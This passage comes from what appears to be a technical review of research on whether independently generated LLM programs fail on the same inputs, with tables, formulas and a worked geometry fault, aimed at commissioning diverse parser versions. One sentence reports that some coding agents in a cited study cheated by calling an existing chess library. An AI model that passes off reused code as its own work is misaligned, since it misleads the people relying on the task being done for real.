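Jangra and Muresan tried three ways of getting more variety from a single model. First, they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance goes into picking each word. Second, they asked for five solutions in one answer. Third, they asked for one solution, showed it to the model and requested a fundamentally different algorithm, continuing until they had a chain of five solutions. They ran the second and third methods ten times each, which again gave 50 solutions per problem.

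The strongest of the three models in this test was Google's Gemma 4 31B. These are its results at equal pool sizes:

| Method | Solutions that passed | Model's Vendi score | Human score on the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 76.9% | 3.42 | 13.18 |
| Temperature 0.8 (the standard setting) | 76.8% | 4.14 | 13.15 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 76.4% | 4.58 | 13.16 |
| Five solutions in one answer | 73.0% | 7.45 | 13.01 |
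| Repeated requests for a different algorithm | 74.2% | 8.83 | 13.31 |

Repeated requests more than doubled the score and lowered correctness by less than three percentage points. This method reached 70.5% of the human score on the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions from both the model and humans, and 66% across all the problems in the table's last row. Microsoft's Phi-4, a weaker model, gained less. Its score rose from 3.22 to 4.16, while the share of its solutions that passed fell from 31.4% to 24.0%.

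Using more models helped less than changing the request. A pool of ordinary solutions from all 24 models scored 6.69 at the human pool size, compared with 4.32 for the best single model and 8.83 for Gemma with repeated requests for variety. Combining solutions from three models, all asked for variety, raised the score only to 9.53, at about three times the cost. Lee and colleagues also found small gains from merging the solutions of three models. Their effective number of algorithms rose over the best single model by 0.015 on AtCoder problems and by 0.203 on CodeForces problems.

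Pooling adds so little partly because models tend to use the algorithms that are popular among humans. For each problem, the benchmark includes two human solutions chosen to differ in their algorithms. The more popular an algorithm was among humans, the more often models used it, with an average correlation of 0.695, where 1 would be a perfect match. If a commissioner replaces one model with another, the second will probably start from the same popular approach.

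Small design choices proved harder to vary than whole algorithms. On problems where the two human solutions differed only in their data structures, ten solutions from repeated requests to Gemma included both choices 23.3% of the time. Other human solutions did so 79.6% of the time. In a parser, such a choice might be whether to copy each message into a new buffer or keep a position in the original one. Many mistakes depend on these choices, including Mongoose's endless loop, which came from moving a reading position backwards.

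### Variety at the price of independence

A model that has seen its earlier solutions no longer writes independently. Eckhardt and Lee's formula fits versions written in separate sessions, but not when the second request includes the first program. Versions written that way have forced diversity, which can be better or worse than independence.

The three parsers show both possibilities. A model that sees the first parser and must use a different algorithm might replace `int` with a loop over the digits. The two versions would then fail together on signs and underscores less often than two separately written ones. But the model might also copy the first parser's slice without adding the missing length check. If the first parser misreads a rule of the specification, the second can inherit the mistake, even if a model working from the specification alone would have read the rule correctly.

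*DivAlgo* can't show which effect is stronger, because it excludes the solutions that failed its tests and doesn't check the rest for shared bugs. A commissioner can avoid the copying and keep the variety by having one session list possible approaches in words, then having a fresh session write each version from the specification and the name of one approach. That way, no session sees another version's code.

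This only works if models follow the instruction. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) asked three models to solve three textbook tasks with named algorithms. The models used the named algorithm in 118 of 120 runs, counting different labels for the same method as a match, and every program passed its tests. Jangra and Muresan had less success with contest problems. When they asked for a kind of approach that a model did not normally choose, its solutions matched the request 34.7% of the time, up from 15.4% without the instruction. Well-known parsing methods such as recursive descent, in which each grammar rule gets its own function, are closer to the textbook tasks than to the contest problems. Checking the code is still worthwhile, since a model may use a different method from the one requested.

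### Irrelevant words in the request

If the request doesn't name an algorithm, details unrelated to the specification can influence which one the model uses. Narula and colleagues ran 46,535 trials on 11 programming tasks. They kept each task the same and changed a short cue, such as a role for the model, a type of project or a team name.

One task was to write a parser that calculates the value of an arithmetic expression. Python's `eval` function is a dangerous shortcut for this because it runs any text it receives as code. Of the classifiable programs, 70% used `eval` when the cue called the project a prototype, 6% when it mentioned an interview, and 14% when there was no cue. The other programs written without a cue used recursive descent or the shunting-yard algorithm, which temporarily holds operators on a stack. Recursive descent was more common with the "production" cue, and shunting-yard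 with the "teaching" cue.

A parser that calls `eval` on incoming bytes would let the sender run its own code inside the monitor. The tests did not detect this problem. With the prototype cue, 97% of the programs passed, more than with any other project type, presumably because Python's own parser handled the input. Each of these percentages comes from only 35 runs across 15 model configurations, but a difference between 70% and 6% is too large to be due to chance.

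The evidence is weaker for cues with no relevant meaning. Narula and colleagues report that team names, project codenames and colours shifted the choice of algorithm by 26 percentage points on average. The shift for each model and task is the largest gap between any two cues of the same type, and each cue had only five runs. Some of those gaps would appear by chance, because models sometimes changed algorithms between identical requests even at temperature zero. The median shift was zero, so these cues made no difference in at least half of the cases.

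Still, versions from the same project often share more than the specification. Coding tools add system instructions, project files and existing code to each request, and if that material makes one algorithm more likely, it does so in every session. Starting each version in an empty project with only the specification would remove this influence. Randomly changing the project's name would be a poor way to create variety, because its effects would be unpredictable.

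### Why the programs resemble each other

Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, offer three hypotheses for why code from different models looks alike: the models learned from overlapping collections of public code, they have similar architectures, and contest problems allow only a few valid approaches. In their plot of code embeddings, programs from ten model families overlapped, but so did human programs, so the plot does not show that the models' programs resemble each other more than they resemble human programs.

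Shared training code would explain why different models use the approaches that are popular among humans, and why a pool of 24 models gains so little. But the popular approach may also be the easiest, so models trained on different code might use it too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different code, which none of these studies did.

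There is direct experimental evidence that rewarding only correctness during training is another cause. The model writes several programs for a problem, software tests them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the ones that passed. Every passing program earns the same reward, even if it is nearly a copy of another. Approaches that already succeed often therefore get the most reinforcement, and correct alternatives can become rarer.

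Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three small open models with a reward for correctness only, and compared the programs the models wrote before and after. Variety, measured as one minus the average JPlag similarity, fell in 57% of 2,745 comparisons and rose in 36%. On average it fell by only 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the reward so that a program earned credit only if the whole group would have failed without it, variety rose in 67% of comparisons, by 0.123 on average. When they added a direct reward for dissimilar programs, variety rose in 77%, and the share of correct programs increased more than under the correctness-only reward.

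The experiment shows that the choice of reward can narrow or widen a model's range, and that a model can write correct code without a narrow range. It doesn't show how much of the gap in *DivAlgo* comes from the reward. The models had at most eight billion parameters, the programs were short, and the average loss of variety was far smaller than the gap between models and humans. Training to follow instructions can also have mixed effects. Lee and colleagues compared a DeepSeek model before and after such training, and found that its range of algorithms narrowed on AtCoder's introductory problems but widened on harder ones.

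The third explanation, that few valid approaches exist, is true of some easy problems. Lee and colleagues looked through human solutions to introductory problems and found that most used the same algorithm. But this explanation can't account for the whole gap, because humans and models solved the same problems in *DivAlgo* and the humans produced far more variety. Gemma's results with repeated requests also suggest that other valid approaches existed, since the model could write many of the missing ones when asked.

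A parser for a monitor may be closer to the easy problems. If every message has a fixed header with a length field, almost any correct parser will read the length, compare it with the bytes available and copy the content. Asking a model for a fundamentally different algorithm might then produce a needlessly complicated program with new faults. The useful differences between versions would be in smaller decisions, such as how each converts the length and whether it checks the length before using it.

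## What to vary: the model, the language, the prompt or the temperature

Someone commissioning several versions of a parser can easily change four things between versions: the model, the programming language, the wording of the prompt and the temperature. The studies of algorithms show how such changes affect the code, and two studies from July 2026 measured how they affect the inputs on which programs fail. Neither found that failures were generally independent. One found that changing the model helped far more than changing the language or the prompt, while the other also reported large gains from changing the language.

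### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompts. One prompt simply stated the problem, one told the model to reason step by step, and one asked for an unconventional solution. The study generated five programs for each combination of model, language and prompt, or 900 per problem. The temperature was always 0.6, so the results don't show what effect changing it would have. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but did not include the largest models of the time.

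Nogueira and colleagues chose the problems from a collection of 1,651, leaving out those that were too easy or too hard for an earlier batch of model-written programs and those whose human solutions averaged fewer than 50 lines. Each new program first had to pass three basic tests, and 40.8% did not. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Of all the programs, 40.2% passed everything and 19.0% failed at least one of these further tests. The comparison of failures uses only that 19.0%, because programs that passed everything have no failures to compare.

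Nogueira and colleagues first compared the code itself with a similarity score called CodeBLEU. The score is weighted 20% on matching sequences of words, 40% on the program's grammatical structure and 40% on how data moves between variables. Two C++ programs from the same model scored 0.76 on average, and two from different models scored 0.55. Using the same prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. Most of the difference between models was in surface wording, so the lower score does not mean a second model found a different solution.

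For failures, they calculated a $Z$ for each pair of programs. The observed overlap $O$, the independence baseline $E$ and the failure counts $F_i$ and $F_j$ are the same as in Knight and Leveson's analysis, but the denominator suits a small number of tests $T$:

$$Z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_i F_j (T-F_i)(T-F_j)}{T^2(T-1)}}}.$$

The mean $Z$ was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, where independence would give 0. Both are small compared with the 1986 figures, but $Z$ cannot get much bigger with so few tests. Two programs that fail on exactly the same tests out of $T$ have a $Z$ of $\sqrt{T-1}$, which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.5 for 21. The mean for ordinary tests is therefore at least two thirds of the maximum. Part of the rise on edge cases also comes from having more tests rather than greater overlap. The share of pairs whose failures overlapped significantly more than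 chance rose less steeply, from 65.9% to 71.8%.

Changing the model made the most difference. Pairs of programs from different models had a mean $Z$ 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model on ordinary tests, and 0.78 lower on edge cases. Changing the prompt made a difference of only 0.03. Changing the language had an intermediate effect. The mean $Z$ was 2.34 for two Python programs and 1.88 for Python paired with Java, but still 2.09 for C paired with C++.

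Some pairs of models were much better than others. The pair with the lowest $Z$, at 0.80, was GPT-OSS (an open model from OpenAI) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models, had a $Z$ of 2.40 as a pair. A commissioner who picks two models without testing them could get either result.

### How much of the possible gain voting achieved

Nogueira and colleagues then combined programs by majority vote in groups of three or five, counting a group as correct on a problem only if most of its programs passed every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. These figures probably cover only ordinary tests, because at most about 68% of the admitted programs passed every test once edge cases were included.

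A small gain can mean that the programs fail together or that they were so good that voting had little left to improve. Redundancy effectiveness separates the two by dividing the actual gain by the gain that independent failures would have allowed:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{\text{group's reliability} - \text{members' average reliability}}{\text{reliability if independent} - \text{members' average reliability}}.$$

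Suppose each version passes 99% of tests. A single version then passes ten tests in a row about 90.4% of the time, and three independent versions that vote do so 99.7% of the time. If a real group of three does so 94.4% of the time, it has gained 4.0 of a possible 9.3 percentage points, so its effectiveness is 0.43. In the study, the overall effectiveness was also 0.43 for groups of three and was 0.44 for groups of five, so the extra versions brought the result hardly any closer to what independence would allow.

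The table gives the effectiveness of groups that share a model, language or prompt, and of groups that contain at least two different ones.

| What the group shares or varies | Three, same | Three, varied | Five, same | Five, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All twelve models did better on this measure when their programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of their own. In absolute terms, same-model groups of three versions were slightly more reliable than mixed groups (0.92 compared with 0.90), but this is a side effect of filtering out programs that failed the basic tests. Strong models had more programs left, so they supplied more of the same-model groups.

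The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, which is a good reason to find the best single model first. In a vote, two wrong versions can overrule a correct one, so adding a weaker model can make the result worse. But if a monitor raises an alarm whenever two versions disagree, instead of taking a vote, a weaker second version can still expose a mistake in the stronger one, though it also causes more false alarms.

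### Sixteen failure patterns, mostly from one cause

Nogueira and colleagues also looked for the mistakes behind the failures in about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. On one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different failure patterns, but most of the programs had the same underlying mistake. The task was to work out whether values on a grid are connected, which depends on how they are arranged. These programs relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid, so they could not distinguish between two grids of the same size with different layouts. Half of the 34 programs came from two models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

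On other problems, the shared fault was obvious. For one problem, 254 programs used a slow method where a fast one existed, and they all failed on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

On a fixed set of tests, having 16 failure patterns is an advantage, because versions that fail on different tests disagree, and comparing them exposes the error. But a hostile sender can look for inputs outside that set. If several parsers misunderstand the format in the same way, one message may well exploit the mistake in all of them. Different failure patterns are therefore reassuring only if the versions also fail for different reasons.

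### Pairs that fail only when both members fail

Almeida and colleagues used fewer tasks, three problems from an online contest site, but far more programs per task. For 3n+1, a program must find the length of the longest number sequence that a simple rule produces from starting points between two given numbers. For Factovisors, it must determine whether one number divides the factorial of another, and for Factors and Factorials, it must count how often each prime number occurs in a factorial. Fourteen models wrote 24,800 programs for each task, in C, C++, Java and Pascal, at temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 where the model allowed a choice. Almeida and colleagues compared these with programs that people had submitted to the site before language models were common.

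They combined programs in pairs that fail only when both members fail on the same test. This is closer to a monitor that compares two parsers than a majority vote is, although a monitor would also notice if both were wrong in different ways. They measured the benefit with an improvement ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average failure probability of one program}}{\text{average failure probability of a pair}}.$$

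If every program has the same faults, the pair fails as often as one program and $R$ is 1. If each program fails with probability $p$ and their failures are independent, the pair fails with probability $p^2$, so $R$ is $1/p$. The same $R$ can therefore be excellent or poor, depending on how reliable the programs are. To compare groups fairly, Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs from each pool until the average failure probability reached a chosen level.

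| Task and failure probability | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, $10^{-4}$ | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, $10^{-5}$ | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

In both cases, the best pairs contained one human program and one model program. For some pools in the 3n+1 task, these mixed pairs failed together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Miller's model allows for this negative covariance. On Factovisors, the mixed pairs' ratio of 407 is almost twice the ratio for two human programs, but less than half a percent of what independence would give.

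The 3n+1 results also suggest why human and model programs failed differently. About 43% of the human programs failed on a cluster of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models did. The tests pair every number from 1 to 100 with every number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in exactly 3,725 of them. Many programmers had probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Parsers can contain similar assumptions, for example that the fields of a message always arrive in the same order. Programs from the open models had trouble with the same number of tests, and their failures closely matched those of the human programs, so using a model does not guarantee failures that differ from those of human programmers.

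Changing the language produced some of the largest ratios. On 3n+1, at a failure probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, a C++ program paired with a Java program, both written by models, had a ratio of 44,378. Independence would give 20,000, and pairs of model programs drawn from all four languages pooled had a ratio of 4,790. On Factovisors, at $10^{-4}$, the C++ and Java pairing had a ratio of only 349, compared with 817 for human programs in the same two languages. In the human data, pairing programs in closely related languages, such as C and C++, usually gained little over pairing two programs in the same language.

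Using a rare language adds the risk that many of the programs won't work. For 3n+1, 65.7% of the models' Pascal programs failed every test or did not run, leaving too few reliable ones to compare at the strictest levels.

Raising the temperature helped pairs of model programs on two of the tasks. The ratio peaked at the highest setting, 1.5, reaching 3.51 for 3n+1 and 4.73 for Factovisors. These figures are so much lower because they cover all the admitted programs, including the bad ones. But the number of usable Factovisors programs fell from 3,723 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5. The remaining programs may have come from a different mix of models, which could explain part of the gain. Temperature made no difference when a model's program was paired with one written by a human.

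### Why the largest ratios mislead

A ratio in the hundreds sounds as if the two programs have very different faults, but it can arise even when all the faulty programs fail together. Suppose that one program in 400 is faulty, and that every faulty program fails on the same 20 of 5,000 tests. The average failure probability of one program is then

$$\frac{1}{400} \times \frac{20}{5000} = 10^{-5}.$$

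A pair fails only if both programs are faulty, which happens once in 160,000 draws, and the test is one of those 20. The ratio is therefore 400, almost exactly the figure for human–model pairs on Factovisors. The ratio is high because two faulty programs are rarely paired, but when they are, the second program gives the commissioner no protection.

With 5,000 tests, any program that fails at least one has a failure probability of at least $2 \times 10^{-4}$. A pool can therefore average $10^{-5}$ only if at least 95% of its programs pass every test, and $10^{-7}$ only if at least 1,999 out of 2,000 do. The ratios at these levels depend on whichever faults remain in a small minority of programs. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can inflate the gain.

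The ranking can also change with the level. On Factovisors, human pairs led model pairs 212 to 119 at $10^{-5}$, but model pairs led 657 to 330 at $10^{-6}$.

The most extreme ratio was over 2.9 million, for 3n+1 pairs of one human program and one program from an open model. Almeida and colleagues call it deceptive because, they say, open models failed so often and so randomly that their failures rarely coincided with the human ones, while the human program provided nearly all of the pair's reliability. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their method, which compares pools of equal average reliability. A few remaining faults that happened not to overlap would be enough to produce the ratio. Under either explanation, the ratio is not a reason to choose a weak model.

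On Factovisors, the commercial models were the better choice. Pairing a human program with one from a commercial model gave a ratio of 1,251 at $10^{-5}$, compared with 167 for an open model. The commercial models also wrote far more programs that passed every test.

### A task that most models got wrong

In Factors and Factorials, the input is a number from 2 to 100. Of the human programs in the pool, 74% passed all 99 tests. Only 12% of the commercial models' programs did, although these models did better than humans on the other two tasks. On 98 of the 99 tests, more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs failed, and the same was true of the open models' programs on every test.

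Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble with the exact output format, regardless of how well they calculated. They do not report checking this, but it fits the results. If 98 of the 99 inputs were hard, they included at least one of 2! and 3!, which are both easy to factorise. Raising the temperature hardly helped either. The improvement ratio for two model programs stayed at about 1.15, close to the value of 1 for programs that always fail together.

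Having models write more parsers would do little about a shared fault, such as a timestamp they all write in the same wrong form. Adding a few examples of the exact output to the specification would be a much easier remedy than another version.

### Where the evidence conflicts

The two studies give different impressions of how much the programming language matters, partly because they use different measures. Almeida and colleagues describe varying the language as a catalyst for diversity, while in Nogueira and colleagues' data it raised redundancy effectiveness only from 0.37 to 0.44. Almeida and colleagues' ratios of 4,790 and 44,378 reflect a small absolute difference in failure rates, since a pair fails about once in 96 million tests at the lower ratio and once in 890 million at the higher. Nogueira and colleagues measured redundancy effectiveness on 224 problems chosen because models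 often got them wrong.

The tasks and filters also differ. On longer problems, models often chose a method that was wrong or too slow, and translating it into another language does not fix it. Small arithmetic tasks may depend more on details that vary between languages, such as how large a number each can store. Nogueira and colleagues kept only programs that passed three basic tests. Almeida and colleagues kept any program that passed one test, then removed the worst until the pools matched. The faults left in the C++ pool after that may have come from different models than those in the Java pool, in which case some of the apparent effect of language is an effect of the model.

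Other evidence on language is also mixed. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes 34 chess engines that coding agents wrote in 17 languages. The agents' choice of features and the way they coded them varied between families of languages. But a few agents cheated by calling an existing chess library. An agent that calls an existing parsing library has likewise not written a new version. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that mistakes "tend to be language independent". Ron and colleagues also found versions in different languages, and from different agents, that failed on exactly the same inputs.

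Only Almeida and colleagues tested how temperature affects failures, and they found moderate gains. Those gains do not fit well with a finding by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), that programs from a single model remain similar when the temperature or the prompt changes. The two results may be compatible, since programs can become somewhat more varied and still be similar.

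Changing the prompt appears to have little effect in Nogueira and colleagues' data, but a general request for an unconventional solution does not tell the model what to avoid. The effect appears large in *DivAlgo*, where repeatedly asking for another algorithm more than doubled the variety of one model's algorithms. However, *DivAlgo* did not measure variety in failures.

Studies agree more about combining models. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) also supports using models from different families, because even weak models solved a few problems that no other model did. However, Jangra and Muresan found that pooling 24 models widened the range of algorithms less than asking one model for variety.

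### Models from different countries

If different models help, models with very different training might help more. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) compared the problem to psychology experiments that rely on American undergraduates. He said that hiring programmers from different cultures is difficult, but using models trained mainly on text from different cultures, such as Chinese and American ones, is easy. He gave no data. In the same discussion, Tockey (2026) argued that models learn common defects from existing code. Thomas (2026) recalled that people taught in much the same way make the same oversights, and suspected that several models might similarly share weaknesses.

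The argument depends on whether the models' training differs in ways that affect code. Outside programming, there are signs that a model's origin matters. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), which examines how models describe communities that live across national borders, reports an error called "political substitution" that occurred only in Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2 in the main set and Qwen3.6-Max in a second set. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) tests whether models can find English equivalents for Chinese internet slang. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max were more often misled by literal translations, while three American models mostly chose phrases with a similar use but the wrong meaning.

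Chinese and American sources probably differ on politics and slang, but they may not differ on how to parse a length field, because programmers everywhere use the same languages, libraries and standards. Almeida and colleagues suspect that models share biases because they are trained on the same public code.

The few relevant figures for code do not support Jones's argument. Among the pairs that Nogueira and colleagues single out, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an American and a Chinese model, had the most overlap in their failures. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both American, had the least. These figures don't refute the argument either, because the first pair was weak and the second included the strongest model in the study. A fair test would compare pairs of equally capable models, from the same country and from different countries, on the same coding tasks.

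Choosing models from different developers can also make little difference. Kim and colleagues analysed 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points. In a set of 349 models, a shared developer added nearly seven points and a shared architecture added nearly eight.

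More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and finds that question difficulty explains little of it. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. One possible reason is that their weaker models kept making simple mistakes that the stronger ones avoided. Another is that Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same test. Identical wrong answers are the greater danger for a monitor, so it would be unwise to assume that two newer, better models will fail more independently.

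### What to vary first

None of these studies tested parsers on input from a hostile sender, so the order below is a judgement based on results from contest problems. The changes with the best evidence come first, though the order also takes cost into account.

1. Change the model. Start with the one that writes the most reliable parser on its own, then add the best model from another developer. If two candidates are equally good, a difference in country is a reasonable way to choose between them. Before paying for a third version, test how much the first two overlap.

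2. Add a human-written version if the budget allows. Human–model pairs had the best ratios in the table above, although that evidence comes from very small programs. For a public format, a mature existing parser may serve, provided that it follows the monitor's specification and that the models do not see its code.

3. Change the language, choosing two that models write well but that differ in how they handle memory and numbers. Rust and Java are a better pair than C and C++. The gain in logic errors may be small, but the change also guards against compiler faults and memory errors.

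4. Assign a different parsing approach to each version. This costs almost nothing and can change the algorithm, but its effect on shared failures is still unknown.

5. Leave the temperature at its standard setting. A higher one produces more broken programs, and it made no difference to pairs that already combined human and model code. General requests for creativity are not worth the effort either, since they barely changed which tests the programs failed.

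## Testing whether the versions fail on the same inputs

Only a test can show whether the finished versions fail on the same inputs, whatever the commissioner varies. The experiment that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus published in June 2026 is a useful template. They followed Knight and Leveson's 1986 procedure and used the same specification, but gave it to coding agents instead of students. A coding agent is a language model with a harness, the software that lets it edit files, run code and correct its mistakes.

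### From 69 attempts to 48 versions

The program receives up to 100 radar points, along with parameters such as lengths and radii. It checks fifteen conditions. The first, for example, is true if two consecutive points are further apart than a given length. A table in the input specifies how to combine the conditions, and the program signals a launch only if every relevant combination is true.

Ron and colleagues asked five agent systems (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode), running various models, to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. They made one attempt with each of 69 combinations of agent system, model and language. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and 48 did: 18 in Python, 17 in Rust and 13 in Pascal. Of the 21 rejected attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five crashed immediately and only four gave a wrong answer. Shape of Code points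 out that the agents had no chance to fix a rejected program.

An acceptance test of this size catches only frequent failures. A version that fails on a proportion $p$ of inputs passes $n$ random tests with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = (1-p)^n.$$

The worst of the 48 versions later failed on 10,469 of a million inputs, so it had about a 12% chance of passing 200 such tests. Many of the others failed on 419 inputs, so each had a 92% chance of passing. It would take about 7,150 tests to have a 95% chance of catching a version with that failure rate.

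A commissioner should therefore use the acceptance test to remove programs that barely work, then measure the overlap in failures on a much larger set of new tests. Reusing the acceptance tests would reveal no failures, because every admitted version has already passed them.

### Counting the coincident failures

Ron and colleagues ran the 48 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with an oracle's. Twenty-seven versions never failed. To find out whether the other 21 failed together more often than chance would explain, they used the same group test as in 1986. If version $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and failures are independent, the chances that no version fails on a given input and that exactly one does are

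$$P_0 = \prod_i (1-p_i), \qquad P_1 = P_0 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the versions failed independently, the expected count over $T$ tests would be $T(1 - P_0 - P_1)$. Again, $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the observed count exceeds this value.

| Versions | Number | Expected coincident failures | Observed | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 | 29.2 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 | 80.7 |
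| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 | 186.9 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 | 253.3 |

Ron and colleagues rejected independence if $z$ was above 2.576 or below −2.576, and every row is far beyond that limit. The whole group has the lowest $z$, but this is weak evidence that mixing languages helped a great deal, because the observed number of coincident failures hardly changes between rows. The lower $z$ comes from a higher number expected by chance, and the version with 10,469 failures accounts for about 85 of those 115 expected failures. One poor version can thus make a group's failures look more independent than they are, so the calculation is worth repeating without the worst one.

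### Comparing the versions in pairs

The group figure doesn't show which versions fail together. For that, Ron and colleagues calculated the correlation φ (phi) between the failure vectors of each pair. With the observed overlap $O$, the baseline $E = F_i F_j / T$ and the failure counts $F_i$ and $F_j$, it is

$$\varphi = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{F_i F_j (1 - F_i/T)(1 - F_j/T)}}.$$

Two versions that fail on exactly the same inputs have a φ of 1. Zero and negative values mean the same as they do for $Z$. The $Z$ that Nogueira and colleagues used for pairs is φ multiplied by $\sqrt{T-1}$. Unlike $Z$, φ does not grow with the number of tests, so it better measures how large the overlap is.

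A low φ can be misleading when one version fails much more often than the other. Suppose one version fails on 419 inputs, and another fails on those and 10,050 more. Their φ is about 0.2, even though the second version fails every time the first one does. Dividing the number of shared failures by the smaller failure count gives 1, which indicates complete overlap.

φ is undefined if either version never fails, so it is defined for 146 of the 761 pairs written in different languages. In 81 of those 146 pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. The table compares pairs in different languages with pairs in the same language, whose figures are derived from the published totals.

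| Pairs | With a measurable φ | Identical failures | φ of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) | 40 (27%) |
| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) | 16 (25%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |

Changing the agent or the language made identical failures somewhat less common, but more than half of the measurable pairs still had them.

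If version A fails on exactly the same inputs as B, and B on the same inputs as C, then A and C match too, so matching versions form groups. With 21 failing versions, there can be 121 matching pairs only if sixteen versions form one group, which makes 120 pairs, and two others form a separate pair. The counts for each combination of languages imply that the group of sixteen contains eight Rust, four Python and four Pascal programs. All sixteen fail on the same 419 inputs.

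The 1986 student programs varied more in how they failed. Twenty-one of them failed at least once, the same number as in the new experiment, but no two of these failed the same number of times, so no two had identical failure vectors.

### The wrong circle

The 419 failures come from conditions 9 and 14, which both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs the radius of the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many versions calculated the radius of the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles differ only when one angle of the triangle is larger than 90 degrees.

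Take the points A = (0, 0), B = (8, 0) and C = (4, 2), and suppose that the permitted radius is 4.5.

1. The sides AC and BC are each $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.47, and AB is 8. The triangle is flat, with an angle of about 127 degrees at C.

2. A circle centred on the middle of AB, at (4, 0), with a radius of 4 passes through A and B. C is only 2 from the centre, so it lies inside. No smaller circle can hold two points that are 8 apart, so this is the smallest one.

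3. The circumcircle has its centre at (4, −3) and a radius of 5, since A, B and C are all exactly 5 from that point.

4. The correct answer is that the points fit, because 4 is less than 4.5. A faulty version compares 5 with 4.5 and concludes that they don't fit.

A theorem in Princeton's *COS 226 Programming Assignment Checklist* also shows the mistake. Every arc of 180 degrees or more on the smallest enclosing circle must contain at least one of the points. All three points lie on the upper half of the circumcircle, so its lower half is empty and a smaller enclosing circle must exist.

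A correct program needs an extra case for triangles in which the square of the longest side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The radius is then half the longest side. Here 64 is greater than 40, so the radius is 4. Ron and colleagues print a faulty Pascal program, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, that first checks that no side is longer than twice the permitted radius. That check is correct but not enough, and our triangle passes it because 8 is less than 9. The program then calculates the circumcircle and gets the wrong answer.

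The mistake affects the result for this triangle only when the permitted radius is at least 4 and less than 5. Below 4, the points don't fit in either calculation, and from 5 upwards they fit in both. This is one reason faulty versions pass so many random tests, even though someone who knows about the fault can trigger it every time.

Condition 2 applies the same circle test to consecutive points, but the Rust programs never failed on it. This is probably because each of these conditions is true if just one set of three points doesn't fit in the circle. With 20 points, there are 18 sets of consecutive points, so a program that misjudges one set still gets the right result if any other set doesn't fit. Condition 9 requires gaps between the points. With gaps of eight points each, there are only two sets, so a mistake about one of them is more likely to change the result.

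Tests for a parser have to avoid the same kind of masking, so each test message should contain only one error. If a message contains both a false length and invalid text, a parser that never checks the length may still reject it because of the text, and so pass the test.

### An angle with two correct answers

Conditions 3 and 10 caused a different kind of disagreement. They test whether three points form an angle smaller than $\pi - \varepsilon$ or larger than $\pi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a parameter. The specification's glossary allows the angle to be measured clockwise or anticlockwise. In exact arithmetic the direction doesn't affect the result, because an angle $\alpha$ becomes $2\pi - \alpha$ in the other direction, so an angle below the first limit becomes one above the second, and vice versa.

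But programs must use a supplied function, REALCOMPARE, to compare numbers, and it checks only the first six significant digits. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 3 and the angle is 0.141591.

- Measured one way, the program compares 0.141591 with $\pi - 3$, which is 0.141593 to six digits. The angle is smaller, so the condition is true.
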